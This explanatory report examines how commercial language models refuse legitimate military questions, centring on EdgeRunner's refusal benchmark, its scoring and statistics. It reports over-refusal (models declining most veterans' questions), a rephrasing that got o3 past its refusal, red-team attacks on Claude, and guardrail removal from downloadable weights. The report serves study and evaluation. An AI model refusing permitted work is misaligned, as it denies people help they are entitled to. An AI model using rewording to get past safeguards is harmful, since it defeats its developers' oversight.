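# Testing the refusals of commercial language models for military use

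## What is being tested, and why do armed forces test it?

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to written requests. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, come from companies that serve the general public, but armed forces now use them too. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched Genai.mil, a portal with a specialised version of Google's Gemini. A month later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Elon Musk's company xAI would also become a supplier, with its model Grok, according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026).

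A commercial model is any language model built for general sale or release, including one whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) anyone can download. These models have guardrails, a loose term for anything that keeps a model from giving certain help. A refusal is when a model declines a request for reasons of safety or policy. Companies set their guardrails with the whole public in mind, but soldiers and intelligence analysts have lawful reasons to ask about things that a company would rather not explain to a stranger. Defence organisations and their contractors therefore ask these models the questions that their own people would ask, and record which ones the models answer.

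A medic might ask a model how to treat a blast wound, and a patrol leader might ask which signs along a road suggest an ambush ahead. Both want to keep people alive, but they use words (explosion, injury, attack) that also appear in requests from people who mean harm. If the model declines either question, that is a false refusal, which means turning down a request that is lawful and legitimate for the person who makes it. The opposite error is wrongful compliance, which means helping with a request that the model should have declined. If someone planning an ambush asks about the same roadside signs in order to hide them, answering is wrongful compliance, even if the wording matches the patrol leader's exactly.

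Requests like this, where the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, are usually called *dual-use*. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test collection built around this problem, keeps the underlying task roughly fixed within each set of prompts and varies the intent from benign through dual-use to malicious. This works when the wording shows the intent, but in military use the wording often doesn't. The patrol leader's question is legitimate because of who she is, and the model may have no way of knowing that.

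### How a commercial model comes to refuse

Most refusals start in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to handle sensitive requests. For each category of request, the company writes a specification of what a safe reply may contain. Developers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant specification and record its reasoning and reply. A second model, which also has the specification, removes the unsafe replies. The developers then train on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the request, so that the finished model learns to follow the specification without being shown it. Next, in a round of reinforcement learning, the model produces new replies, scoring models grade them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

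What the grade rewards has changed. OpenAI's earlier models learned a boundary: comply on one side of it, decline on the other. For GPT-5 the company multiplied two scores,

r = h × s,

where s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reply keeps to the safety specification, and h, also from 0 to 1, measures how helpful it is. With made-up numbers, a complete answer that breaks the specification earns 1 × 0 = 0. A curt "no" that helps hardly at all earns perhaps 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general overview with a pointer to proper sources might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and so training favours the overview. OpenAI moved its policy on wrongdoing in the same direction. The old test was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for something illicit, and the new one is whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

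This is probably an improvement for the general public, and Yuan and colleagues report that it made replies both safer and more helpful. It may help a patrol leader less. A careful overview that earns a good grade in training can count as a deflection in a military test, meaning a reply that neither declines nor answers. A provider could therefore reduce refusals this way without giving the patrol leader any more useful information.

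Yuan and colleagues also show how inconsistent a trained boundary can be. OpenAI's o3, trained in the older way, fully answered one wording of a technical question about pyrotechnics and refused another that asked for the same information. OpenAI chose that example to motivate its new method, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure it. The experiments used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a model judged the user's intent from the prompt alone. The results are therefore much less informative about where the boundary falls for military personnel than for consumers.

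The provider can change a model's trained behaviour by training it again. If the weights are downloadable, anyone with the skill and the hardware can do the same. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells models to the military, has retrained a model of its own that is derived from OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports this work.

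A model may also have a runtime filter, separate software that blocks requests or replies while the model is in use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested one such system on live traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in December 2025, and that the filter refused 0.05% of queries. Because few customers ask about explosives, this low overall rate gives little idea of how often the filter would block a combat engineer's queries.

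From the outside, it can be hard to tell a filter from the model behind it. FitzGerald and colleagues sometimes got blank replies in their tests. They presumed that runtime filters caused these and counted them separately from refusals, because a filter is much easier to change or remove than a model's core behaviour. The presumption is reasonable, but they could not look inside the providers' systems to check it.

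Who can change a filter depends on who runs the servers and what the customer has negotiated. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, only customers Microsoft has approved may switch off the filters on OpenAI's models, and government customers apply on a separate form, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. OpenAI kept control of the filters in its February 2026 contract with the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself. The models stay in the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates the filters with "full discretion" over them, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Information reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A customer that has downloaded the weights and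 runs the model on its own machines decides for itself whether to have a filter.

The remaining layer consists of the provider's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model, and any contract that amends it. These documents take effect only through people, who train models to match the rules, set filters accordingly and cut off customers who break them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor its restrictions for government customers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may permit selected agencies to do, but keeps the bans on designing or using weapons, on domestic surveillance and on disinformation. Anthropic considers, among other things, an agency's legal authorities and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic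 has largely been about this layer.

A model can refuse requests that its supplier's contract permits. OpenAI's contract lets the Department of War use its models for "all lawful purposes", with exceptions for certain uses in surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions. In its announcement of the contract, OpenAI also says that it is not supplying models without safety training, so a model may still refuse an analyst's request that is lawful and within the contract. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for models free from usage-policy constraints on lawful military applications, as Albergotti reports, but lifting those constraints does not remove refusals that a model learned in training. The contract does not show which permitted requests a model will refuse, so someone has to test the model to find out.

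### Red-teaming, and what "exceeding" a guardrail can mean

Much of this work is called red-teaming, which means authorised, deliberate probing of a system to find failures before an adversary or a user does. The US armed forces used the term as early as the 1960s, when a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers.

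The term "red-teaming" covers many kinds of testing. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to plan later rounds. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers could be hand-picked specialists, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models, and the choice affected what they found. Crowdworkers short of time kept returning to areas where bad replies were easy to get, which can leave harder areas untested. Examples of the harmful behaviour became public in only three of the six cases. A contractor's assurance that it has "red-teamed" a model is therefore worth little until the buyer knows who tested it, which version they tested, and what they were looking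 for.

Red teams in the AI industry mostly look for wrongful compliance, so they count a refusal as a success. A military buyer testing for false refusals would count the same reply as a failure. Two teams could therefore run the same questions on the same model and report opposite results.

The phrase "exceeding a model's guardrails" causes similar confusion because people use it for three largely unrelated activities.

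Testing often only means finding out which requests a model refuses. The tester asks legitimate questions, without disguising them or changing the model, and records the responses. In EdgeRunner's main test, for example, US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions meant to be realistic, common in service and likely to be refused.

Testers may also act as adversaries in a controlled test, trying with permission to get past a model's guardrails and obtain help it should withhold, usually so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Feffer and colleagues report that one red-teaming exercise on an early version of Claude produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released so that others could test their own models.

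Someone entitled to change a model's guardrails can also make it refuse less. The models Anthropic built for US national security agencies "refuse less" when they handle classified information, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Microsoft customers can get modified filters through an approved application. From here on, "refusal reduction" means any authorised change that makes a model decline less often.

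Evidence from one of these activities does not carry over to the others. A model that refuses most of a medic's honest questions may still answer a a patient attacker, as the o3 example suggests, since a change of wording was enough. A red team that gets past a guardrail has found a weakness, but this does not authorise anyone to use the model that way in the field. When a model's weights can be downloaded, an engineer may be able to remove a guardrail without anyone in the chain of command having agreed to it.

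### The case for fewer refusals

EdgeRunner makes the operational argument most directly. FitzGerald and colleagues write that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers have to understand how terrorists operate to defend against them. Soldiers also need information when they are in danger and short of time. The company therefore argues that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. A medic treating a casualty, for example, cannot spend two minutes rewording a question until the model accepts it.

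The time lost to a refusal matters more for some users than for others. An analyst at a desk may be frustrated by a refusal but can rephrase the question, ask a colleague or open the manual. FitzGerald and colleagues base their argument on the nature of the work and cite no incident in which a refusal harmed a unit. They did measure how often models refuse, and one commercial model refused 98.2% of the veterans' questions.

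Officials from the Trump and Biden administrations have also noticed the mismatch. Hegseth complained in January 2026 of models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Mieke Eoyang, who worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon under Biden, told Politico that guardrails made for civilians, especially those that discourage violence, conflict with the job of planning for lethal force. Albergotti reports both remarks. Eoyang's point was that public models may not suit military use. Someone who agrees could conclude that the armed forces should buy something else, without wanting the guardrails on Claude or Gemini loosened.

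EdgeRunner, which sells military models, also concludes that armed forces should buy something else. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend building military models with no training data that teaches them to refuse such questions. In April 2026 the company released WarClaw, an assistant that searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. It has contracts and research agreements with US Special Operations Command and with the school that trains the Army's special forces, according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026). EdgeRunner's founder, Tyler Saltsman, co-wrote the paper. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but the company chose questions that models were likely to refuse and has not released the veterans' set, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

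The company's position is also more moderate than the word "eliminating" in its title suggests. FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the behaviours that keep soldiers from carrying out a mission. They list other guardrails, including those against harassment, unlawful impersonation and the exposure of personal data, and say that many of these should stay. Their whole argument depends on what counts as "legitimate". The model is badly placed to judge that, so someone has to decide beforehand which questions, from which users, qualify.

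One reply is that the same knowledge helps attackers, who can use a good account of the signs of an ambush as a list of things to conceal. This seems to me decisive, in the harder cases, against loosening a model that the public can use, because anyone who copies the patrol leader's wording can get the same answers. It has much less force against a separate model on a closed network, like Claude Gov, where the agency knows who its users are. It regains some force when the model is taken outside secure premises. EdgeRunner's models can run on site with no internet connection, which is part of their appeal, but a copy on captured or stolen equipment would answer its new owner just as readily. FitzGerald and colleagues accept that military models need strong protection even when their training data is entirely public.

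The other reply is that a fluent wrong answer may be worse than none. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that these models fabricate by their nature and cope badly with situations unlike their training data, which are common in war. She says their accuracy is often around 50%. No single figure can hold across tasks as different as summarising a memo and planning a raid, but the concern doesn't depend on that figure. If the model refuses to answer, the medic falls back on his training, but he may follow a confident, mistaken instruction about the wound. Some people at Anthropic fear this kind of misplaced trust, according to Albergotti.

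A model may also answer a request without being able to do the task. Vendors of specialised military systems told Defense One (2026) that models like Claude cannot do the detailed time and distance calculations needed to decide where and when munitions must be in place. These vendors have a commercial interest in saying so. But if they are right, even a model that never refused would give planners fluent answers to problems it could not solve.

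This defence of today's refusals is weaker than it first appears, because a model trained to decline dangerous subjects refuses on the basis of the subject. It may decline the blast-wound question even when it has the right answer, and accept a harmless question when it does not. A model that admits when it lacks the knowledge would protect the medic. FitzGerald and colleagues count such admissions separately from refusals, and every model they tested made them less than 1% of the time on the veterans' questions.

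## How is a military refusal test built and scored?

EdgeRunner published its refusal test in March 2026 and believes it is the first made for military questions. The company asks each model a fixed list of questions, sorts the replies into categories and reports the percentage in each. The results depend heavily on who writes the questions and how the replies are sorted.

For the main set, FitzGerald and colleagues asked the veterans to write all 221 questions from scratch, without AI help, and to think of users of different ranks, jobs and levels of experience. Each question had to be likely to draw a refusal, be one that a soldier would actually ask, and be of a type that comes up fairly often. EdgeRunner calls such a set "gold" because experts wrote every word. Its "silver" sets contain material that AI helped to produce and experts checked, and its "bronze" sets contain questions that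 no military expert has reviewed.

The veterans chose questions that they expected models to refuse, so a model that refuses 60% of them would probably refuse a far smaller share of a unit's daily requests. If such questions made up 2% of those requests, refusing 60% of them would come to 1.2% of all requests, plus any refusals among the rest. The true share could be higher or lower than 2%, since FitzGerald and colleagues call the questions common on the veterans' judgement and give no counts from real use. The choice of questions and format can also greatly affect the refusal rate. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a multiple-choice test of military rules, the model that refused most often refused only 1.7% of the questions.

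The set also contains only questions that its writers consider legitimate, so a model that would help with anything, even a massacre, would score 100%. Tests that pair lawful with unlawful requests are designed to detect such models.

EdgeRunner tested 31 publicly available models and three military models of its own. It reached most of the public models through the paid interfaces that commercial developers use, so the results apply to the versions sold to the public, not to Claude Gov or the version of Gemini on Genai.mil. The company's account of its method doesn't mention telling the models who is asking, so they seem to receive a patrol leader's question much as they would a stranger's. Some of the refusals might disappear if the models were told they were serving a military unit on a closed network, but the test can't be used to estimate how many.

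### Sorting the replies

Scoring has two stages. First, a program searches each reply for 61 words and phrases that often appear in refusals, ignoring capitalization. The list includes obvious ones, such as "sorry", "I can't" and "I'm unable", and everyday words, such as "safe", "never", "content" and "danger". If a reply contains none of them, it apparently counts as an answer and isn't checked further. If it contains any, the program passes it to a judge model, a second language model that sorts the tested model's replies into categories.

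The judge can label a reply a refusal, a deflection (such as a generic summary or a change of subject) or "lacks information", which applies when a model declines because it lacks the information to answer. The judge can presumably also pass a reply as a real answer, since many good answers contain words like "safe".

Suppose a medic asks how to treat a blast wound, and the model gives a full answer that includes a warning never to pull out an embedded fragment. The reply goes to the judge because it contains the word "never", and the judge should label it an answer. If the model instead offered two sentences on staying calm and calling a doctor, the judge should label the reply a deflection. If the model said it had no training material on blast injuries, the label should be lack of information, and the medic would at least know to look elsewhere.

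Blank replies, presumably caused by runtime filters, do not count as refusals. They stay in the total, so they lower the answer rate, which is the share of test questions to which the model gives a real answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% of the veterans' questions and returned a blank for 12.8%. Leaving out the blanks would raise its answer rate to 53.4% (46.6 / 87.2). The lower figure describes the service a commercial customer gets, while the higher one estimates what an agency might get with the filter off. That estimate assumes the model would answer the blocked questions as often as the others, which is doubtful because a filter is likely to block the most sensitive questions, and the model may well refuse those too.

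The refusal test scores a mistaken instruction as highly as a sound one because it does not check the model's answer to the medic against a manual. EdgeRunner measures accuracy separately, using question sets with reference answers from official doctrine. A buyer who looked only at the answer rate could choose the model that guesses most often.

FitzGerald and colleagues settled on two stages after tens of rounds of adjustment, with people checking the results. A phrase search alone cannot tell a refusal from a deflection or an admission of ignorance. A judge model alone marked many full answers as refusals or deflections. The researchers attributed this to the judge's own safety training, because replies about violence triggered the behaviour it had learned for dangerous content and it labelled them refusals.

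The phrase search prevents this mistake only when an answer contains none of the 61 markers. A detailed reply about the signs of an ambush will very likely contain "danger" or some form of "violent", so the program will send it to a judge with the same kind of safety training that caused the mistake. Some full answers may therefore still count as refusals.

The scoring can also err in the other direction, because a bland overview that contains no marker never reaches the judge and so counts as an answer. OpenAI's newer training method rewards careful overviews, so this error could matter more as other companies adopt similar methods. The marker list is broad enough that most long replies probably contain at least one entry, which limits the error. Still, EdgeRunner's reported deflection rates on the veterans' questions, from 0% to 21.3%, may be somewhat low.

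### Whether the judge is right

EdgeRunner's main judge is Selene 1, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that the company Atla trained further for judging. To see whether the choice of judge mattered, FitzGerald and colleagues also used Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and compared the judges' labels for the same material. Selene agreed with Gemma 98.6% of the time and with gpt-oss-120b 99.0%, while Gemma and gpt-oss-120b agreed with each other 99.4%. They conclude that the choice of judge is not important, at least among these three.

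That conclusion seems right, but it does not show that the labels are correct. If 50 out of 1,000 replies were full answers about explosives and all three judges labeled them as refusals, the judges could agree on every reply and still be wrong about 5% of them. This is a realistic concern because all three judges are general-purpose models or derived from one, and developers usually train such models to be cautious about violent content. Agreement would be much better evidence if the judges had unrelated weaknesses.

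High agreement is also easier to reach when most replies belong to one category. Suppose that two judges each call 90% of replies refusals and 10% answers, and that they do so at random. They will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With a = 0.986 and c = 0.82, kappa is about 0.92. The judges' agreement would therefore survive the correction quite comfortably in this made-up case, though kappa, like the raw percentage, cannot detect a mistake that the judges share.

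To find such mistakes, people have to label a sample of replies themselves and compare their labels with the judge's. FitzGerald and colleagues checked replies by hand while developing the method, but they have not published an error rate, and they list a human-labelled dataset as future work. The dataset would not need to be large. If people labelled 300 randomly chosen replies and the judge matched them on 95%, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The sample should include replies that the phrase search counted as answers, or nobody would find the deflections it missed. Having two people label each reply independently would also help, because a soldier and an engineer may well disagree about how general a summary can be before it stops being an answer.

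### How much 221 questions can show

Even with perfect labels, a set of 221 questions leaves a good deal to chance. Another group of veterans following the same instructions would have written different questions, and each model would have scored a little differently on them. The usual estimate of this sampling error, for an answer rate p on n questions, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval, meaning that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For an answer rate of 42.4% on 221 questions,

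1.96 × √(0.424 × 0.576 / 221) = 0.065,

which is 6.5 percentage points either way. The interval runs from 35.9% to 48.9%.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an answer rate of 42.4%, and xAI's Grok 4 had 42.1%. This gap of 0.3 points is too small to distinguish the two models, since one question out of 221 is about 0.45 points. A gap smaller than one question is possible only if EdgeRunner ran the questions more than once and averaged the results. The published percentages fit three runs, or 663 replies per model, in which case Gemini 3 Flash gave 281 answers and Grok 4 gave 279.

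Repeat runs are useful because a model can answer a question one time and refuse it the next, but they do not add new questions. If a model treats each question the same way every time, three runs provide no more information than one. If its replies vary a lot, the true margin of error falls somewhat below 6.5 points, but it reaches the 3.8 points that 663 separate questions would give only if the model is equally likely to answer every question.

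Because both models received the same questions, a proper comparison looks at the questions that only one of them answered, not just at whether their intervals overlap. If model A alone answers 20 questions and model B alone answers 10, A leads by 10 questions out of 221, or 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.8 points, so the lead could be luck. If A alone answers 12 and B alone answers 2, the lead is still 4.5 points, but the margin shrinks to about 3.3, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. This comparison needs the results for each question, but EdgeRunner's paper gives only totals for each model. Outsiders can therefore trust large differences, such as that between the highest answer rate among the public models (66.7%) and the lowest (1.5%), but the order of models a few points apart could be luck.

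The margin of error covers only chance variation in which questions the veterans wrote. It doesn't account for mislabelled replies or any bias in the writers' experience. US Army veterans wrote the set, with a Special Forces veteran as the main author, so it may represent a submarine crew or an air base poorly. Ten thousand more questions from the same writers would make the margin very small but wouldn't correct that bias.

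### Larger sets written by language models

A tester needs about 1,070 questions to bring the margin of error down to 3 points when the answer rate is near 50%. Getting veterans to write that many takes time and money. EdgeRunner instead had language models write two larger sets, both of which it classes as bronze.

For one set, the company drew up 62 military subjects, from nuclear strategy and drone swarms to budgeting and personnel management, and had gpt-oss-120b write questions on each. It then removed near-duplicates by measuring how much their content overlapped, and used gpt-oss-120b again to remove requests for illegal activities. That left 1,047 questions, referred to here as the subject set. FitzGerald and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are fairly simplistic and that many are neither realistic nor common. Some use invented terms, and others cannot be answered, such as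 a question about the weaknesses of an unnamed aircraft carrier's electronic-warfare equipment.

The paper's appendix shows a more serious problem. EdgeRunner asked gpt-oss-120b to write requests that a well-behaved assistant *should* refuse, including requests for classified details, whereas the main text describes them as legitimate questions that a model is likely to consider unsafe. Later filtering may have removed the worst of them, but gpt-oss-120b did that filtering too. When another model declines one of these questions, the score doesn't show whether the refusal was false or correct. gpt-oss-120b itself refused 98.9% of the set, which is perhaps unsurprising since it wrote the questions. The subject set is therefore weak evidence about false refusals, even though it has nearly five times as many questions as the veterans' set.

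For the other set, EdgeRunner gave each of the veterans' questions to three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE) and asked for new questions that were similar in spirit but different in content. The models then rated all the results for realism, closeness to the original, variety and quality of language, and the company kept the 1,500 with the highest average scores. This variation set probably stays much closer to what soldiers ask, but no veteran checked the new questions, and the models that rated them had also written them.

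The variation set contains on average about seven questions for every original, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse its relatives. So 1,500 questions do not give as much information as 1,500 unrelated ones. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of questions per family and ρ measures how alike a model's replies are within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). EdgeRunner does not report ρ. If it were 0.5, the 1,500 questions would be worth about 385 separate ones, and the margin at an answer rate of 50% would be 5 points instead of 2.5.

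FitzGerald and colleagues then used Pearson's correlation to check how well results on the synthetic sets track results on the veterans' set. This measure is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlations were above 0.9 for the variation set and 0.6 or higher for the subject set, except in the subject set's "lacks information" category, where it was 0.30.

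With a correlation of 0.6, scores on one set account for only 36% (0.6 squared) of the variation in scores on the other, so individual models can rank differently on the two sets. On the veterans' questions, for example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an answer rate of 46.6%, against 17.5% for Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. On the subject set the order was reversed, with 11.7% for Claude and 56.7% for Command R+. Someone who chose between them using only the subject set would have picked the model that answers far fewer of the veterans' questions.

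The result for "lacks information" was poor because models hardly ever said they lacked information on the veterans' questions, which left little variation for the two sets to share. On the subject set they had good reason to say so, since many of its questions have no answer, and some models did more than 12% of the time. FitzGerald and colleagues make the subject set available on request and recommend that researchers who use it look only at answers, refusals and deflections.

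Scores on the variation set correlate much better with scores on the original questions, partly because the variations were derived from those questions. But correlated scores can still differ a lot in level, as they do here. All 34 models had a higher answer rate on the variations than on the originals, and the rate for Command R+ rose from 17.5% to 69.3%. The models that wrote the variations may have toned the questions down, though EdgeRunner does not test this explanation. A developer could reasonably use the variation set to check whether a new version of a model refuses less than the last one, but not to estimate the share of veterans' questions that the model would answer.

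### People who probe without a fixed list

A tester can give every model the same fixed list of questions and run it again after each update, but the list only covers problems that somebody thought of beforehand. EdgeRunner's test also scores only the reply to a single question, while a real medic who got a refusal would probably explain himself and try again. He might then get a good answer, or lose two minutes and get nothing, but the test counts both cases as one refusal. Testers who are free to follow up can find out which happens, and can find failures that nobody listed.

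The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office tried this kind of probing in autumn 2024. Over 200 clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the Uniformed Services University and the armed services compared how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice as a chatbot. They made more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

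The office ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit. The organisers told volunteers from the military health system to act out realistic situations with fictional patients, such as summarising a record or seeking clinical advice. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias, and had people inside and outside the department review the plan in advance. A Pentagon spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but gave few other details, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025).

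Masking the models was sensible during the exercise, since a clinician who trusts a famous brand may go easier on it. But because the names stayed secret afterwards, a hospital can't use the results to choose between products. The 800 findings are hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations took place. If each of 200 people had ten conversations, there were two findings for every five conversations, but if each had 200, there was one for every fifty. The public accounts also omit how serious the findings were and how many, if any, were refusals. The pilot shows that the Pentagon can organise this sort of testing with its own clinicians, but it provides no refusal rate to compare with EdgeRunner's.

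How organisers recruit and reward testers affects what the testers find. Volunteers may be more interested in AI, or more suspicious of it, than the average military doctor. The Chief Digital and AI Office had offered a financial bounty in a spring 2024 exercise, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. A bounty gives people a reason to look hard but, depending on its terms, could also encourage them to collect many easy findings, as the hurried crowdworkers in Feffer and colleagues' comparison did.

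*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a civilian event at which every table had at least one computer scientist and one clinician. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the technical participants knew how to phrase requests to test a model's limits. The organisers also supplied clinical notes, so that people could ask complex questions without first inventing a patient. A military refusal test could use much the same arrangement. A combat medic would know which questions matter in the field, and an engineer could check whether the model refused because of the subject or because of a single word in the request.

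DefenseScoop reported in January 2025 that officials planned to turn the results of the autumn pilot into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly recommends both standing benchmarks throughout a model's life and red-teaming before deployment. Red-teaming the most advanced models was still on the Pentagon's agenda in September 2025, when Johnson (2025) listed it in a keynote on the department's AI assurance work.

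For refusals, this combination would mean letting medics and patrol leaders question a model freely, then building a fixed set from what they asked. The organisers would need to keep every exchange, including those in which the model helped. They could then draw questions at random from the complete record and estimate how often a model refuses in ordinary work, which the veterans' set was not designed to measure. If they kept only the failures, they would have another collection of questions that models are likely to refuse.

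## How often do commercial models refuse legitimate military questions?

The 31 public models in EdgeRunner's test varied widely in how many of the veterans' 221 questions they answered. DeepSeek R1, a downloadable Chinese model, gave real answers to 66.7%, more than any other public model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano answered 1.5%. The median model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, answered 28.5% and refused 64.6%. Only three models answered more than half of the questions.

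The table shows one model from each of nine developers, with percentages from FitzGerald and colleagues. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Developer | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank, or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 54.3 | 3.0 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 13.4 |
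| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | 28.5 | 6.8 | 64.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 8.7 | 21.3 | 69.7 | 0.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.3 | 0.5 |

These rates are for questions chosen to draw refusals, which other people tend to leave out when they cite the study. Defense One wrote that models rejected commands some 98% of the time, but that figure is for Nova 2 Lite alone. EdgeRunner AI itself, in *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*, cites the study as showing that commercial models often refuse "legitimate military commands". The veterans wrote requests for information, and the test gave the models no commands to carry out.

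### What separates the models

How often a model refuses seems to depend more on who made it than on how capable it is. EdgeRunner tested ten models from Amazon and OpenAI, and none answered more than 12.5% of the veterans' questions. Among other companies' models, only MiniMax M2 answered so few. Size seems to make little difference. Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, answered 38.3%, while the company's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.0%.

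A single setting can also greatly change how often a model refuses. xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast in two modes, one that writes out its reasoning before it replies and one that replies straight away. Without reasoning, the model answered 58.1% of the veterans' questions, the second-best result among the public models, and refused 41.6%. With reasoning, it answered 16.6% and refused 83.3%. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 221 questions.

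FitzGerald and colleagues don't explain this difference. Reasoning may give the model more opportunity to compare a request with the rules it learned in training, but DeepSeek R1 also reasons before it replies, and it answered more than any other public model. On the subject set, which a language model wrote, the two modes of Grok answered at almost the same rate (13.9% without reasoning and 11.4% with it). To interpret a refusal test of "Grok 4.1 Fast", a buyer would therefore need to know which mode the testers used and what sort of questions they asked.

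Refusal rates alone can also rank models in the wrong order, because they leave out deflections, which are replies that neither decline nor help. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered slightly more of the veterans' questions than Grok 4 (43.9% against 42.1%), even though it refused more of them (52.5% against 45.1%), because it deflected only 3.3% while Grok deflected 12.8%. MiniMax M2 had the highest deflection rate, at 21.3%, and deflected more than twice as many questions as it answered.

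On the veterans' questions, OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2, refused about 95% to 97% of the time and deflected about 1%, while the older GPT-4.1 refused 87.3%. This is a little surprising because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to prefer a careful overview to a flat "no", so one might expect fewer refusals and more deflections. The newer models did deflect more on the subject set, between 7.1% and 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for GPT-4.1. Their high refusal rates on the veterans' questions may arise because they often decline first and then offer some general advice, and the judge model labels such replies as refusals. Checking this would require reading the replies, which EdgeRunner has not published.

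### A military model that refuses

EdgeRunner's own model did almost as badly on refusals as the worst commercial models. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made it by further training gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's own tests of military knowledge, which cover subjects such as infantry work, combat medicine and cyber operations.

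EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, and the model it was trained from refused 97.0%. Both answered 3.0%. The extra training taught the model a great deal about military subjects but barely changed how often it refused. A medical unit that chose EdgeRunner 20B for its combat medicine score could still find that it refused a medic's question about a blast wound.

EdgeRunner also tested a second model, EdgeRunner Medium, which it had trained from Mistral Small 3.2, a model from the French company Mistral. EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions and refused 33.8%. The contrast between the two models suggests that a developer who adapts an existing model mostly inherits its refusals. The evidence would be stronger if EdgeRunner had also tested Mistral Small before the extra training, because part of the difference may come from EdgeRunner's own changes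 to each model. The company later altered EdgeRunner 20B to refuse far less, which made it somewhat less accurate.

### A test in which models hardly ever refuse

ARMOR 2025, which researchers at Virginia Tech published in May 2026, reports almost the opposite result. The researchers took passages from three sets of American military rules: the law of war, which covers matters such as whom soldiers may attack and how they must treat prisoners; rules of engagement, which set out when and how troops may use force; and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which governs the conduct of Defense Department staff, including gifts and conflicts of interest.

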